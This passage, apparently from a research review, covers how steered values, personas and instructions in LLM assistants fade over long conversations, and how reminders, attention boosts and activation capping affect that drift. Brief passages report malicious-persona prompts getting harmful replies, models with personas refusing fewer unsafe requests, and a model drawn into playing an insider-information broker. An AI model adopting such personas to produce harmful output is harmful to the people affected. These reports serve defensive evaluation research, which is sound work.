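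*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of a demographic cue can matter more than its content. The researchers measured how adding a cue changed the medical, salary and legal advice given for the same request. Changes from the same type of cue correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users, while changes from different types of cue for the same group correlated at only 0.66.

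This suggests that tests of value steering need another control besides the unsteered baseline. The tester should compare the instruction to favour tradition with an equally long one to favour independence. If both change the advice in the same way, the model is responding to the presence of an instruction rather than to the value in it.

Explicit instructions have drawbacks too. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, especially smaller ones, answered cultural questions better when the prompt stated the cultural context than when only the language implied it. But stating the context also made answers more uniform and stereotyped. An assistant might therefore pass a test for tradition by mentioning grandparents in every reply, even if its advice is poor.

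### Checking the effects on related values

Even if the first reply expresses tradition well, the steering may have changed other values unpredictably. *Steering Geometry* tests whether the side effects of activation steering follow a finer version of the Schwartz circle, with 20 values spaced 18° apart. Its dataset has about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer.

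For each pair of values A and B, the experiment steers the model toward A and measures the change in how often it chooses answers that express B:

T[A,B] = acc(A→B) − baseline(B)

This gives 380 side effects. Some vectors have stronger effects overall, and some values are easier to increase, so the analysis subtracts the average for each steered value and each measured value. The remainder, Tᵣₑₛ, is specific to the pair. The experiment then combines the remainders into a transfer score:

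TWTM = (1/380) Σ Tᵣₑₛ[A,B] · cos(k × 18°)

where k is the number of steps between A and B around the circle. The cosine is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter-turn apart and −1 for opposites. Suppose that, after the subtraction, steering toward tradition raises obedience to rules (its neighbour) by 4 points and lowers independence of thought (its opposite) by 3. These contribute 3.8 + 3 = 6.8 to the sum. If the steering raised both by 4 points, they would contribute 3.8 − 4 = −0.2.

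The experiment compared seven steering methods. Four derive their vectors from activations on contrasting answers, as contrastive activation addition does. The other three optimise a vector to make the model favour the desired answers. This can produce a vector that has the intended effect but has little to do with how the model represents the value.

On the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, contrastive activation addition raised the target value by 11.7 percentage points, and an optimised method called OPT raised it by 9.6. The similarities between vectors from contrastive activation addition had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the similarities predicted by the circle. For OPT, the correlation was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. The side effects also followed the circle more closely for the four activation-based methods than for the three optimised ones.

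The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B is less clear, because three of the activation-based methods also raised the target value by 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 7.5 for the optimised methods. The fourth, ODESteer, raised it by only 6.6 points but still had a correlation of 0.31 with the circle, so steering strength doesn't explain the whole difference. Across all 14 combinations of method and model, fit to the circle predicted the transfer score slightly better than the target gain did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.78, but that difference is too small to establish from 14 cases.

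The results may not carry over to deployed assistants. The fit for contrastive activation addition fell from 0.46 to 0.24 on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5 9B. The side-effect tests covered only base models. A choice between two answers is also easier to measure than written advice, so a company would need to repeat the test on its own assistant's replies.

A reasonable test of whether the steering worked is whether related values move in the predicted direction on average. The test shouldn't require values to form a perfect circle, because people's values don't either. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people demonstrated in conversations and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposing values.

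Prompts can also have uneven side effects. When Kim and colleagues steered models toward pairs of opposing values, one value often dominated the other. For example, conformity dominated hedonism. If the company asks its assistant to respect both tradition and independence, the company should score the two separately, because a combined score could hide a failure in one behind a good result for the other.

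Some side effects fall outside Schwartz's circle of values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that training models toward certain values, even positive or neutral ones, could make them less safe or more likely to present themselves as human-like. A test of Schwartz values could miss both problems, so the company should also repeat its usual safety tests after steering.

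## Testing whether a prompted value lasts through a long conversation

Once the first replies show the target value, a tester can lengthen the conversation without changing anything else. In the wedding case, the bride might discuss caterers, seating and invitations for fifty turns without ever objecting to tradition. If the advice still moves away from tradition, her arguments can't be the cause. Researchers have stated a value once and scored every later reply, asked a model the same questions at several points in one long dialogue, and compared a model's values after conversations on different topics.

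### Stating the value once

Kim and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. At the first turn, they told the model it was a person who "strongly values" or "strongly rejects" benevolence (the +2 and −2 grades on their intensity scale). The conversation then continued to 100 turns with no further steering. They asked a different question from a values questionnaire at each turn, and the ranking evaluator scored each answer separately. They repeated the conversation 50 times for each grade, shuffling the questions every time.

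In both models, the scores drifted toward neutral from both sides, slightly faster for −2 than for +2. Because the questions were shuffled, the average question at turn 90 was as relevant to benevolence as the average question at turn 10, so a run of questions about money near the end, for example, can't have caused the drift. Gemma 3 27B was also the judge, but this can't explain the whole result because Qwen3 showed the same drift.

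Kim and colleagues do not describe a 100-turn run without steering, but comparing their two opposite conditions partly makes up for this. For example, if the answers score +6 and −3 at the start and +3 and −1 at the end, the gap between them falls from 9 points to 4. Any effect of length that shifts both conditions equally leaves the gap unchanged, so the initial instruction must have lost influence.

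The gap doesn't show which instruction lost more of its effect. In the example, the positive score shrank by half and the negative score by two thirds. But if the unsteered model would have scored 0 at the start and +1 at the end, subtracting that baseline gives effects of +6 and −3 at the start, and +2 and −2 at the end. The positive instruction then lost two thirds of its effect and the negative one a third. The finding that negative steering fades faster could therefore be wrong, or even backwards.

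It's also unclear how long an instruction given once should apply. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, distinguish a single request, such as finding a Spanish restaurant, from a standing rule, such as recommending only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search. A model that drops the benevolent role by question 60 may reasonably have read the role as applying only to question 1. A company would normally put the value in the system prompt, which *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found to be a particularly robust way to maintain a persona.

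Newer models follow clear standing rules well. Zhu and Yuan had a simulated user state one rule at the start, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then make related requests without repeating the rule. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted a reply as a success only if it obeyed the rule and answered the current request. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%, but three models did slightly better at turn 12 than at turn 3.

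In a smaller test of the other six models, success on numerical, formatting and logical rules was 94% at turn 12, 96% at turn 30 and 90% at turn 50. Each percentage is based on 72 replies, so the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 is three replies. *SEQUOR* (2026), however, tests longer open-ended conversations, including some in which the user adds or replaces rules, and finds that current models still do not reliably follow the rules.

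A rule about bullet points is easier to test than a value. The rule applies to every request, and a reply either follows it or doesn't, whereas tradition is relevant to only some of the bride's questions and the advice can support it more or less strongly. When a model broke a rule, Zhu and Yuan asked it to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation, and it could in 70 of 79 failures. The same is probably true of values, so asking the wedding assistant at turn fifty what its instructions are would be a poor test of whether it still follows them.

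### Asking the same questions at several points

When the questions are shuffled, turn 10 and turn 90 get different questions in any one run, which adds noise. Asking the same question at both turns would remove that noise, but the first answer would stay in the conversation and could influence the second. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoid both problems with a method called dialogue conditioning. They generate one long dialogue, cut it at several points, and ask the same test questions at each cut. They ask each question separately and keep both the question and its answer out of the dialogue.

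The score after the first k turns is

M(k) = (1/|D|) Σₓ s( f(p, hₖ, x) )

where p is the persona in the system prompt, hₖ is the first k turns of the dialogue, and x is one question from the test set D. The function f is the model, which produces a reply, and s scores that reply. Only hₖ changes between measurements. For a dialogue of T turns and n cuts, the cuts come at

kᵢ = ⌊ i × T / (n − 1) ⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

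where the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 turns and ten cuts, the model answers the test questions after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 turns. The cut at 0 is an ordinary single-reply test, so it gives the starting score.

The experiment used seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played eight fictional characters, including the boastful hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000, and ran with no persona as a baseline. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character about topics such as its childhood and favourite books. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user made everyday requests from a collection of real conversations, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the persona instruction in the system prompt remained part of the input throughout.

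| Measure | Persona-directed dialogue | Goal-oriented dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the character in the dialogue itself | Clearly worse only in the final turns | Worse from turn 7, with no recovery |
| Personality profile | Moves toward the no-persona model | Moves further toward it |
| Quality of answers to questions about the character | Falls | Falls by a similar amount |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | Rises more | Rises |

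As the dialogue went on, the characters' answers became more like the model's usual ones. The rise in refusals is part of this, since models with personas had at first refused fewer unsafe requests than the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used an algorithm to find word patterns that distinguished each character's answers from the baseline's, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston. It found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full dialogue than at the start. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

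The difference between the two kinds of dialogue is less certain than the fading itself. The result at turn 7 comes from replies within the dialogues, where the questions differ. A question about the distance between the poles gives Gaston fewer chances to boast than one about his childhood. When both kinds of dialogue ended with the same test questions, the gap was smaller. Goal-oriented dialogue moved the personality profile closer to the baseline, but mostly not significantly further from the character's correct profile. Fifty turns about catering might likewise hide the assistant's respect for tradition more than remove it. If so, a question about the vows would bring some of it back.

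The effective sample is also smaller than the number of answers, because all the test questions after a given cut share one history, and each combination of model, character and dialogue type had only two dialogues, with the user's messages in different orders. A judge model scored how well the answers fit the character. Its scores matched a human rater's exactly in 64% of cases and within one point on a five-point scale in 94%.

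The main limitation of these tests for value steering is that they measure personality and manner along with values. The personality questionnaire covers traits such as extraversion and openness. Openness overlaps with Schwartz's values because it includes a willingness to question tradition, but the other traits are less closely related to them. Manner and values can also change independently. For example, a wedding assistant that writes like a village elder could lose that voice and still recommend the long ceremony. A tester could keep the dialogue conditioning but replace the questions with requests for advice, and score the responses for the target value.

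Dialogue conditioning doesn't show whether the change comes from the length of the earlier text or its content. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing a real coding session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The researchers copied the session at 12 points and added unrelated questions to the end of each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. They asked the same questions after the filler. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answers kept to the cautious, impersonal manner of a standard assistant. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session, so its content mattered as well as its length.

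This shift had often appeared by the first measurement, and it didn't grow steadily afterwards. If values behave the same way, a test that starts measuring at turn 20 could miss the whole change. The size of the shift is uncertain, though. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, scores from five judge models differed even on the direction of the average shift.

### Changing the topic

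An earlier experiment varied the topic of the conversation. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Each model played a series of well-known people or characters from Tolkien's books, while a second copy of the model played the user. The opening message set one of five topics: a joke, a poem, a grammar correction, a history question or a game of chess. After a short exchange, the model answered a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire in character. Each item was asked separately, after a fresh copy of the conversation. A character's values shouldn't depend on the topic, so a model playing Gandalf, for example, should have given the same answers after a game of chess as after a joke.

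Kovač and colleagues borrowed two measures of stability from psychology. Rank-order stability measures whether differences between people last, such as one person valuing tradition more than another does. To calculate it, they ranked all the characters on one value after each of two topics and correlated the rankings, then averaged over all pairs of topics and all ten values. Within-individual stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, measures whether one person's priorities last, such as valuing benevolence above tradition. To calculate it, they ranked the ten values for one character after each topic and correlated those rankings.

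The two measures can give opposite results, as in this invented example with three personas and three values.

| Persona | Tradition, after chess | Benevolence, after chess | Power, after chess | Tradition, after poem | Benevolence, after poem | Power, after poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | 5.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Teacher | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Pilot | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

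All three personas put benevolence first, tradition second and power third after both topics, so within-individual stability is a perfect 1. But their ranking on tradition changes from priest, teacher, pilot after chess to pilot, priest, teacher after the poem, which gives a rank correlation of −0.5. Their tradition scores were 2 points apart after chess but only 0.2 apart after the poem. The personas had become almost identical on tradition, so tiny differences decided their order.

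Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the most stable model overall, showed a similar pattern. It was the only model whose rank-order stability Kovač and colleagues measured in longer conversations. For the Tolkien characters, this stability fell from 0.42 with two turns before the questionnaire to about 0.16 with 22 turns. Within-individual stability stayed level, and a further check confirmed that the characters were drifting toward a similar profile.

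A tester who followed one character at a time would have concluded that its values were stable. So a company that runs one assistant steered toward tradition and another toward independence should check that their advice still differs at turn fifty. It should also compare each assistant with its target, because neither stability measure tests whether the values are the intended ones. For example, a model playing Gandalf would get a perfect within-individual score if it gave the same ranking after every topic, even if that ranking wrongly put power first.

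For comparison, rank-order stability in people was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Every model playing characters scored lower, even though the people were measured years apart and the models had only switched topic. These models are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the two measures are still useful.

The longer conversations with Mixtral not only had more turns but also used another copy of the same model as the user, and two copies may reinforce each other's habits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. It also cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoid this problem by writing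 the user's messages in advance, but the user then never responds to what the model wrote.

Longer conversations also include more material on their topic, so 22 turns of chess differ from 22 turns of poetry far more than two turns of each do. The fall in stability could therefore come from length, topic or both. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models stayed close to their usual assistant persona during coding and writing but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness. The bride's quarrel with her sister might shift the assistant more than a long series of questions about caterers, even if nobody mentions tradition.

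### Matching the unsteered conversation

A model's values can also shift without steering. In the unsteered conversations of Liscio and colleagues, Qwen3 14B moved 0.87 points from self-direction toward security over ten turns, on a standardised scale, while Llama 3.1 70B moved 0.50 points the other way. Suppose a model steered toward self-direction scores 2.00 at the first turn and 1.13 at the tenth. Whether the steering lasted depends on how the unsteered model moved. If it also fell by 0.87, from 1.00 to 0.13, then Dₖ is 1.00 at both turns and the steering kept its full effect, even though the steered score fell by almost half. If it rose by 0.50, from 1.00 to 1.50, then D₁₀ is −0.37 and the steering no longer works.

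The baseline conversation therefore needs the same length, topics and user messages as the steered one. One way to build it is to send identical user messages to both versions of the model and let each write its own replies, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. The two conversations gradually diverge because they contain different advice. This divergence is appropriate if the tester wants to measure the instruction's total effect, since in real use the replies it has already influenced also become part of the conversation.

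Another way is to delete the instruction from the finished steered conversation, ask the test question again, and compare the two answers. The difference measures how much the instruction itself still contributes at turn fifty. However, the conversation still contains dozens of replies that favour tradition, and the model may continue in the same way without the instruction. A small difference would then mean that the instruction has become redundant, and the advice could still be as traditional as before.

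A simulated user who reacts to each reply makes it harder to match the steered and unsteered conversations. If the steered assistant suggests asking the grandparents and the unsteered one suggests a short ceremony, the user's next questions will differ, and after a few turns the conversations may be about different things. The tester can then compare only averages over many conversations. The tester should also ask both versions the same test questions, using copies of the conversations that are discarded afterwards, so that a difference in topic isn't mistaken for a difference in values.

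## Why expressed values drift, and what reminders do

Prompted values, personas and instructions have all faded in long conversations. The cause isn't obvious, and the remedy depends on it. If the family-advice assistant gives its instruction less weight as the conversation gets longer, the company could repeat the instruction. If the bride's quarrel with her sister has changed how the assistant behaves, the company needs to know which messages have that effect.

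### Less attention to the instruction

When a language model generates a token, its attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of conversation would get P/(P + t) of the total weight. A 200-token system prompt would get 10% after 1,800 tokens of conversation and 1% after 19,800.

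In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. At each turn, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score the answer. Over eight turns, the model followed its own instruction less and less. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

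Li and colleagues then measured attention in a smaller Llama 2 model. In the attention head they plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, that share would have declined smoothly no matter who wrote the text, so the user's messages seem to matter more than the number of tokens. As they acknowledge, though, this shows only that attention and obedience fell together.

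*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tested for a causal link by giving small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in the activations had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In the last layer of Pythia 160M, a very small model, α was 0.65, so the difference after 1,000 tokens was about 22% of its size after 100.

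The experiment then increased the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to offset the growth of the text. This lowered α to 0.25, so about 56% of the difference would remain after the same tenfold increase. Giving the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53, which leaves 30%. Attention to the prompt itself therefore had a causal effect. The full boost also made the model 16% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. A half-strength boost made it 2.6% worse and lowered α to 0.48.

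The boost also affected behaviour. When the system prompt told Qwen2.5 0.5B to answer only in French, 31% of its long answers stayed entirely in French without the boost and 94% with it. In eight-turn conversations with the 1.5B version, the share rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%, but with 32 conversations per condition this could be chance. As a side effect, the boost made the 1.5B model discuss the instruction itself much more often in long single answers. For example, a wedding assistant instructed to respect tradition might keep telling the bride that it has to do so.

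A model's earlier replies can also preserve an instruction. Xiang found that when the text after the prompt was fixed, the trace of the prompt's language faded from the activations much as other traces did. But when the models wrote freely, a classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text 512 tokens later with over 80% accuracy, though it couldn't recover the prompt's genre or small details. A model that has been writing French tends to continue in French even if the instruction has lost its direct influence. Advice that favours tradition might sustain itself in the same way, though probably less reliably, because many sentences express no value.

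### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a finite level. Let dₜ be the distance between a model's behaviour at turn t and the behaviour its goal calls for. Their model is

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + g(dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic change, which depends on the current distance, ηₜ is random variation within fixed limits, and δₜ is the effect of any reminder. If g pushes the distance up when it is small and down when it is large, the distance settles around the level where the expected change is zero.

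Here is an illustration with invented numbers and no randomness:

d(t+1) = 0.8·d(t) + 0.1

Starting from 0, the distance rises to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and eventually settles at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. If a reminder at every turn cuts the added term to 0.06, the distance settles at 0.3 instead. A single reminder would lower the distance only from 0.5 to 0.46, and it would then climb back toward 0.5.

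Even if drift levels off, the instruction may no longer have any effect. This would be the case if the steered model settled at a distance of 0.5 from the target and the unsteered model's distance was also 0.5.

Dongre and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models on two tasks. In one, the models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In the other, they played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. The researchers measured distance as the KL divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same conversation. The distance fluctuated but didn't keep growing.

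This is evidence against runaway drift in short conversations, but only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. To estimate the level at which drift settles, they fitted the line

dₜ₊₁ − dₜ = a + b·dₜ

and calculated −a/b. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the distance back. Rearranging gives dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b)·dₜ, so 1 + b is the fraction of the distance that carries over to the next turn. In the illustration, b is −0.2 and 80% carries over. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05, so almost nothing did. Random variation around a constant average would also give a b near −1, without any drift or restoring force.

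For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, this value means that each deviation would lead to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the distance would never settle. These estimates are probably just noisy, since they come from very short conversations. The distance also includes differences in wording between Llama and GPT-4.1, which exist from the first turn even if both models pursue the goal equally well.

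### How much reminders help

Dongre and colleagues restated the simulated customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The average distance from GPT-4.1 fell by 6 to 12%, and a judge model's scores for how well the replies fit the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Reminders had a less consistent effect on the estimated level at which the distance settles, which fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

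A larger trial compared different kinds of reminder. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 14 turns each. Every two turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages for 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54.

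| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two fixed sentences, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description, when the score had moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviours, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

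Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, because no reminder could take effect earlier. The fitted rates suggest that, with specific corrections, roughly 6 of the nearly 8 points lost were already lost by the second rating. Starting the corrections sooner might therefore help more than improving their wording.

The specific corrections came from a separate model, which was given the latest messages and a list of symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. These corrections therefore contained more information than the other reminders and were better suited to that point in the conversation, and the trial doesn't show which difference mattered. Waiting for the score to move before sending a fixed reminder had no clear overall advantage over sending it on a schedule, at least in these conversations, where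 nobody challenged the persona.

The reminders also wore off quickly. When a reminder was scheduled between two ratings, the average score fell by 0.6 points with the short reminder and rose by 0.8 with the full description. When none was scheduled, the score fell by about 5 points, although this average includes the steep early decline. The researchers deleted each reminder after a single reply, so the effect might last longer if the reminder stayed in the conversation.

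Without reminders, the symptoms were still declining when the trial ended, with no sign of the drift levelling off. In the scenario Leins and colleagues used, the friend never restated the persona. They suggest that drift may differ in conversations about a task, because the other speaker's requests keep bringing up the goal.

Anyone who can write to the model can use reminders, but boosting attention requires access to its internals. Li and colleagues compared repeating the system prompt with their own method, which raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. For example, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2 when k is 0.5. When the two methods reduced general knowledge by similar amounts, the attention method worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. Repetition also uses up space in the context window.

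### Messages that move a model out of character

In the conversations studied in *The Assistant Axis*, some models drifted away from the helpful assistant character that developers train into them. None of the tested models had a system prompt, so weakening attention to an instruction can't explain this drift.

The axis is a direction in a model's activations. To find it, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also had the models answer as themselves. The axis is the average activations for these ordinary answers minus the average for the roles. It closely matches the direction in which the roles differ most, with analysts and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other.

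Adding the axis to the models' activations confirmed that it affects behaviour. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim to be a person or some other being. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

The models stayed close to the assistant end when simulated users asked for practical instructions, technical explanations or edits. They moved away from it when users demanded that they reflect on their own nature, asked them to write in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. This suggests that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, although that message depends on the earlier conversation.

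If so, changing the subject should reverse the drift, and one example fits this. A user persuaded Qwen to play a broker who sold inside information, and the model moved far from the assistant end. It moved back after the user made several ordinary requests for explanations, and in half of the repeated runs it then refused to help with a fake passport. The wedding assistant might likewise recover once the bride stops talking about her sister and returns to the seating plan.

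The researchers also tested a direct remedy, activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 6, nothing changes. The cap worked best when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ close to the assistant's average position.

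Capping reduced harmful replies by almost 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, so many would still work. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, and some other settings did reduce performance.

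For value steering, the bigger drawback is that capping holds a model to its default character. A company that wants its assistant to argue from tradition may be deliberately steering it away from that character, in which case the cap could weaken the target value too.

### Two models talking to each other

Many tests of long conversations use a second model as the user, which can itself cause drift. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, pairs of models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of the same model, the conversations ended in a region of text space typical of that model, whatever the topic. Neutral discussions without assigned sides showed the same pattern.

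When two different models talked, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved further toward its partners than Claude Haiku did, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.27 on a scale where 0 means the model ended where it would have with its own copy and 1 means it reached its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself.

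Positions in text space reflect style as well as opinion, so the models also rated their stance separately during each debate. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models generally moved toward neutral from whichever side they had been given, while Grok held a strongly supportive position. Models whose writing styles converge therefore don't always move closer in opinion.

A model playing the bride could pull the assistant toward its own habits in this way, and the tester might mistake this for the instruction losing its effect. That model might also soften its objections as the conversation goes on, which would make the assistant look more stable than it would be with a real bride.

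### Telling the explanations apart

If a reminder reduces drift, that doesn't show what caused the drift, because reminders would help under most of these explanations. Repeating an instruction gives it more attention, reduces the distance from the target, and changes the content of the latest messages. To find the cause, a tester needs comparisons that change only one of these at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it | Remedy |
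|---|---|---|---|
| Less attention to the instruction | Boost attention to it without adding text | The value returns | Repeat the instruction, or boost attention to it |
| Content of the conversation | Replace the conversation with filler of equal length, or switch to a practical task | Filler causes little drift, or the switch reverses it | Correct the model after the messages that cause drift, or cap activations |
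| Influence of another model | Use fixed user messages, or a different model as the user | The drift disappears or changes direction | Test with fixed messages and real people |

The levelling-off model doesn't belong in this table because it describes the course of drift but explains little about its cause. A tester could check the model by starting some conversations close to the target and others far from it, then seeing whether they end at the same level. The conversations have to be long, because a tester who measured only a short stretch near the end could mistake a slow decline for a stable level. If the effect of an instruction shrinks as t^(−0.6), for example, it loses about three quarters of its strength between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, but only a third between 10,000 and 20,000.

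Existing experiments suggest that drift has more than one cause. Ding and colleagues compared a real coding session with filler, and also tried shuffled and unrelated sessions. These changed the model's manner about as much as the original session did, so the kind of content mattered more than the exact history. But the experiment measured the model's usual manner, not how well it followed added instructions, so weaker attention could still be a reason that those instructions fade.

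The direction of drift is also evidence about its cause. In the experiment of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, assigned characters drifted back toward the model without a persona, as they would if the instruction were weakening. The user messages were fixed, so a second model could not have influenced the result. In the emotional conversations in *The Assistant Axis*, models moved the other way, out of their default character. A steered assistant could therefore lose its target value during routine questions about caterers and then drift somewhere else during the quarrel with the sister.

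### From instructions and personas to values

Most of this evidence concerns instructions, personas or style, so we can't use the 87% reduction in the decline of a simulated student's symptoms to estimate how a reminder would affect drift in expressed values.

The model's default leaning also matters more for values. Suppose an unsteered model scores −2 for tradition on a scale from −10 to +10, and an instruction raises this to +4. If the instruction loses half its effect, the score falls to +1 and the advice barely supports tradition. If the same model scores +2 for independence and an instruction raises this to +5, losing half the effect leaves +3.5, which still clearly supports independence. A company that steers toward a value the model already favours may hardly notice the drift, while one that steers against the default may need frequent reminders.

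To test whether reminders preserve a value, the company should run steered conversations with no reminder, with a reminder about tradition, and with an equally long reminder about something irrelevant, such as formatting. It should score the advice both immediately after each reminder and several turns later, because the first reply may only repeat the reminder's words. It should also include requests to which tradition isn't relevant, such as the bride asking for a spreadsheet formula. If the assistant brings up the grandparents in response, the reminders are too strong.

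## Testing steering against a user who prefers the opposite value

The bride also steers the assistant when she writes that it is her own day, but in the opposite direction from the company. Liscio and colleagues tested similar situations with pairs of language models. They steered one model, the assistant, toward a Schwartz value, while the other played a user who pushed toward the same value or the opposite one. Both values were acceptable in every case.

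### Steering both sides of the conversation

The assistants were Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, all open models well behind today's best. Gemma 4 31B played the user in every conversation. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, for example in a choice about whether to leave a stable job for more independent work. Another five set universalism against power, for example in a choice about whether to spend a limited budget on one's own department or on the whole organisation. The researchers wrote the first user message in each scenario, and Gemma wrote the later ones. Every conversation lasted ten turns.

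There were seven conditions. In one, neither side pushed toward a value. In two, only the user did, once in each direction. In two more, the steered assistant and the user pushed the same way, and in the last two they pushed opposite ways. The four conditions with a steered assistant used four steering methods:

- A fixed system prompt named the target value.
- An adaptive prompt added reminders. A judge model rated each reply from −2 to +2, and a negative rating triggered a correction, with firmer wording for −2.
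- Contrastive activation addition added a steering vector at constant strength.
- A soft version of activation addition reduced the strength when the activations already pointed toward the target.

Each scenario therefore had 3 + 4 × 4 = 19 setups. Across ten scenarios and three models, there were 570 setups, and the researchers ran each one five times with different random seeds.

The soft version replaces the strength α with

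α′ = α · σ(−h·v)

where h·v measures how far the activations h point along the steering vector v, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Since σ is always below 1, the soft version is always weaker than the constant one at the same α. A difference between them could therefore come from weaker steering rather than from the adaptation.

### Average effect and net drift

A linear probe scored both values after every reply, and the researchers standardised the scores to make them comparable. The alignment score at turn t is

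A(t) = z_a(t) − z_b(t)

where z_a and z_b are the standardised scores for the two values. They always called the value that the unsteered models favoured a, so a positive A(t) means that the reply leans toward the default. Two numbers summarise a conversation, the average effect TE and the net drift ND:

TE = (1/10) Σ A(t)

ND = A(10) − A(1)

Qwen3's results show why both measures are needed. When a system prompt steered the model toward self-direction and the user preferred security, its score was 2.10 at the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. If the score were exactly 0.25 for all nine later turns, TE would be (2.10 + 9 × 0.25)/10 ≈ 0.44 and ND would be 0.25 − 2.10 = −1.85. The positive average suggests that the steering worked, although the score fell by almost 90% by the second turn.

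Net drift (ND) can't show when the change happened because it uses only two turns. A sudden drop at turn two and a steady decline over ten turns can give the same ND, so a tester should also plot the score at every turn.

### The default leaning usually prevailed

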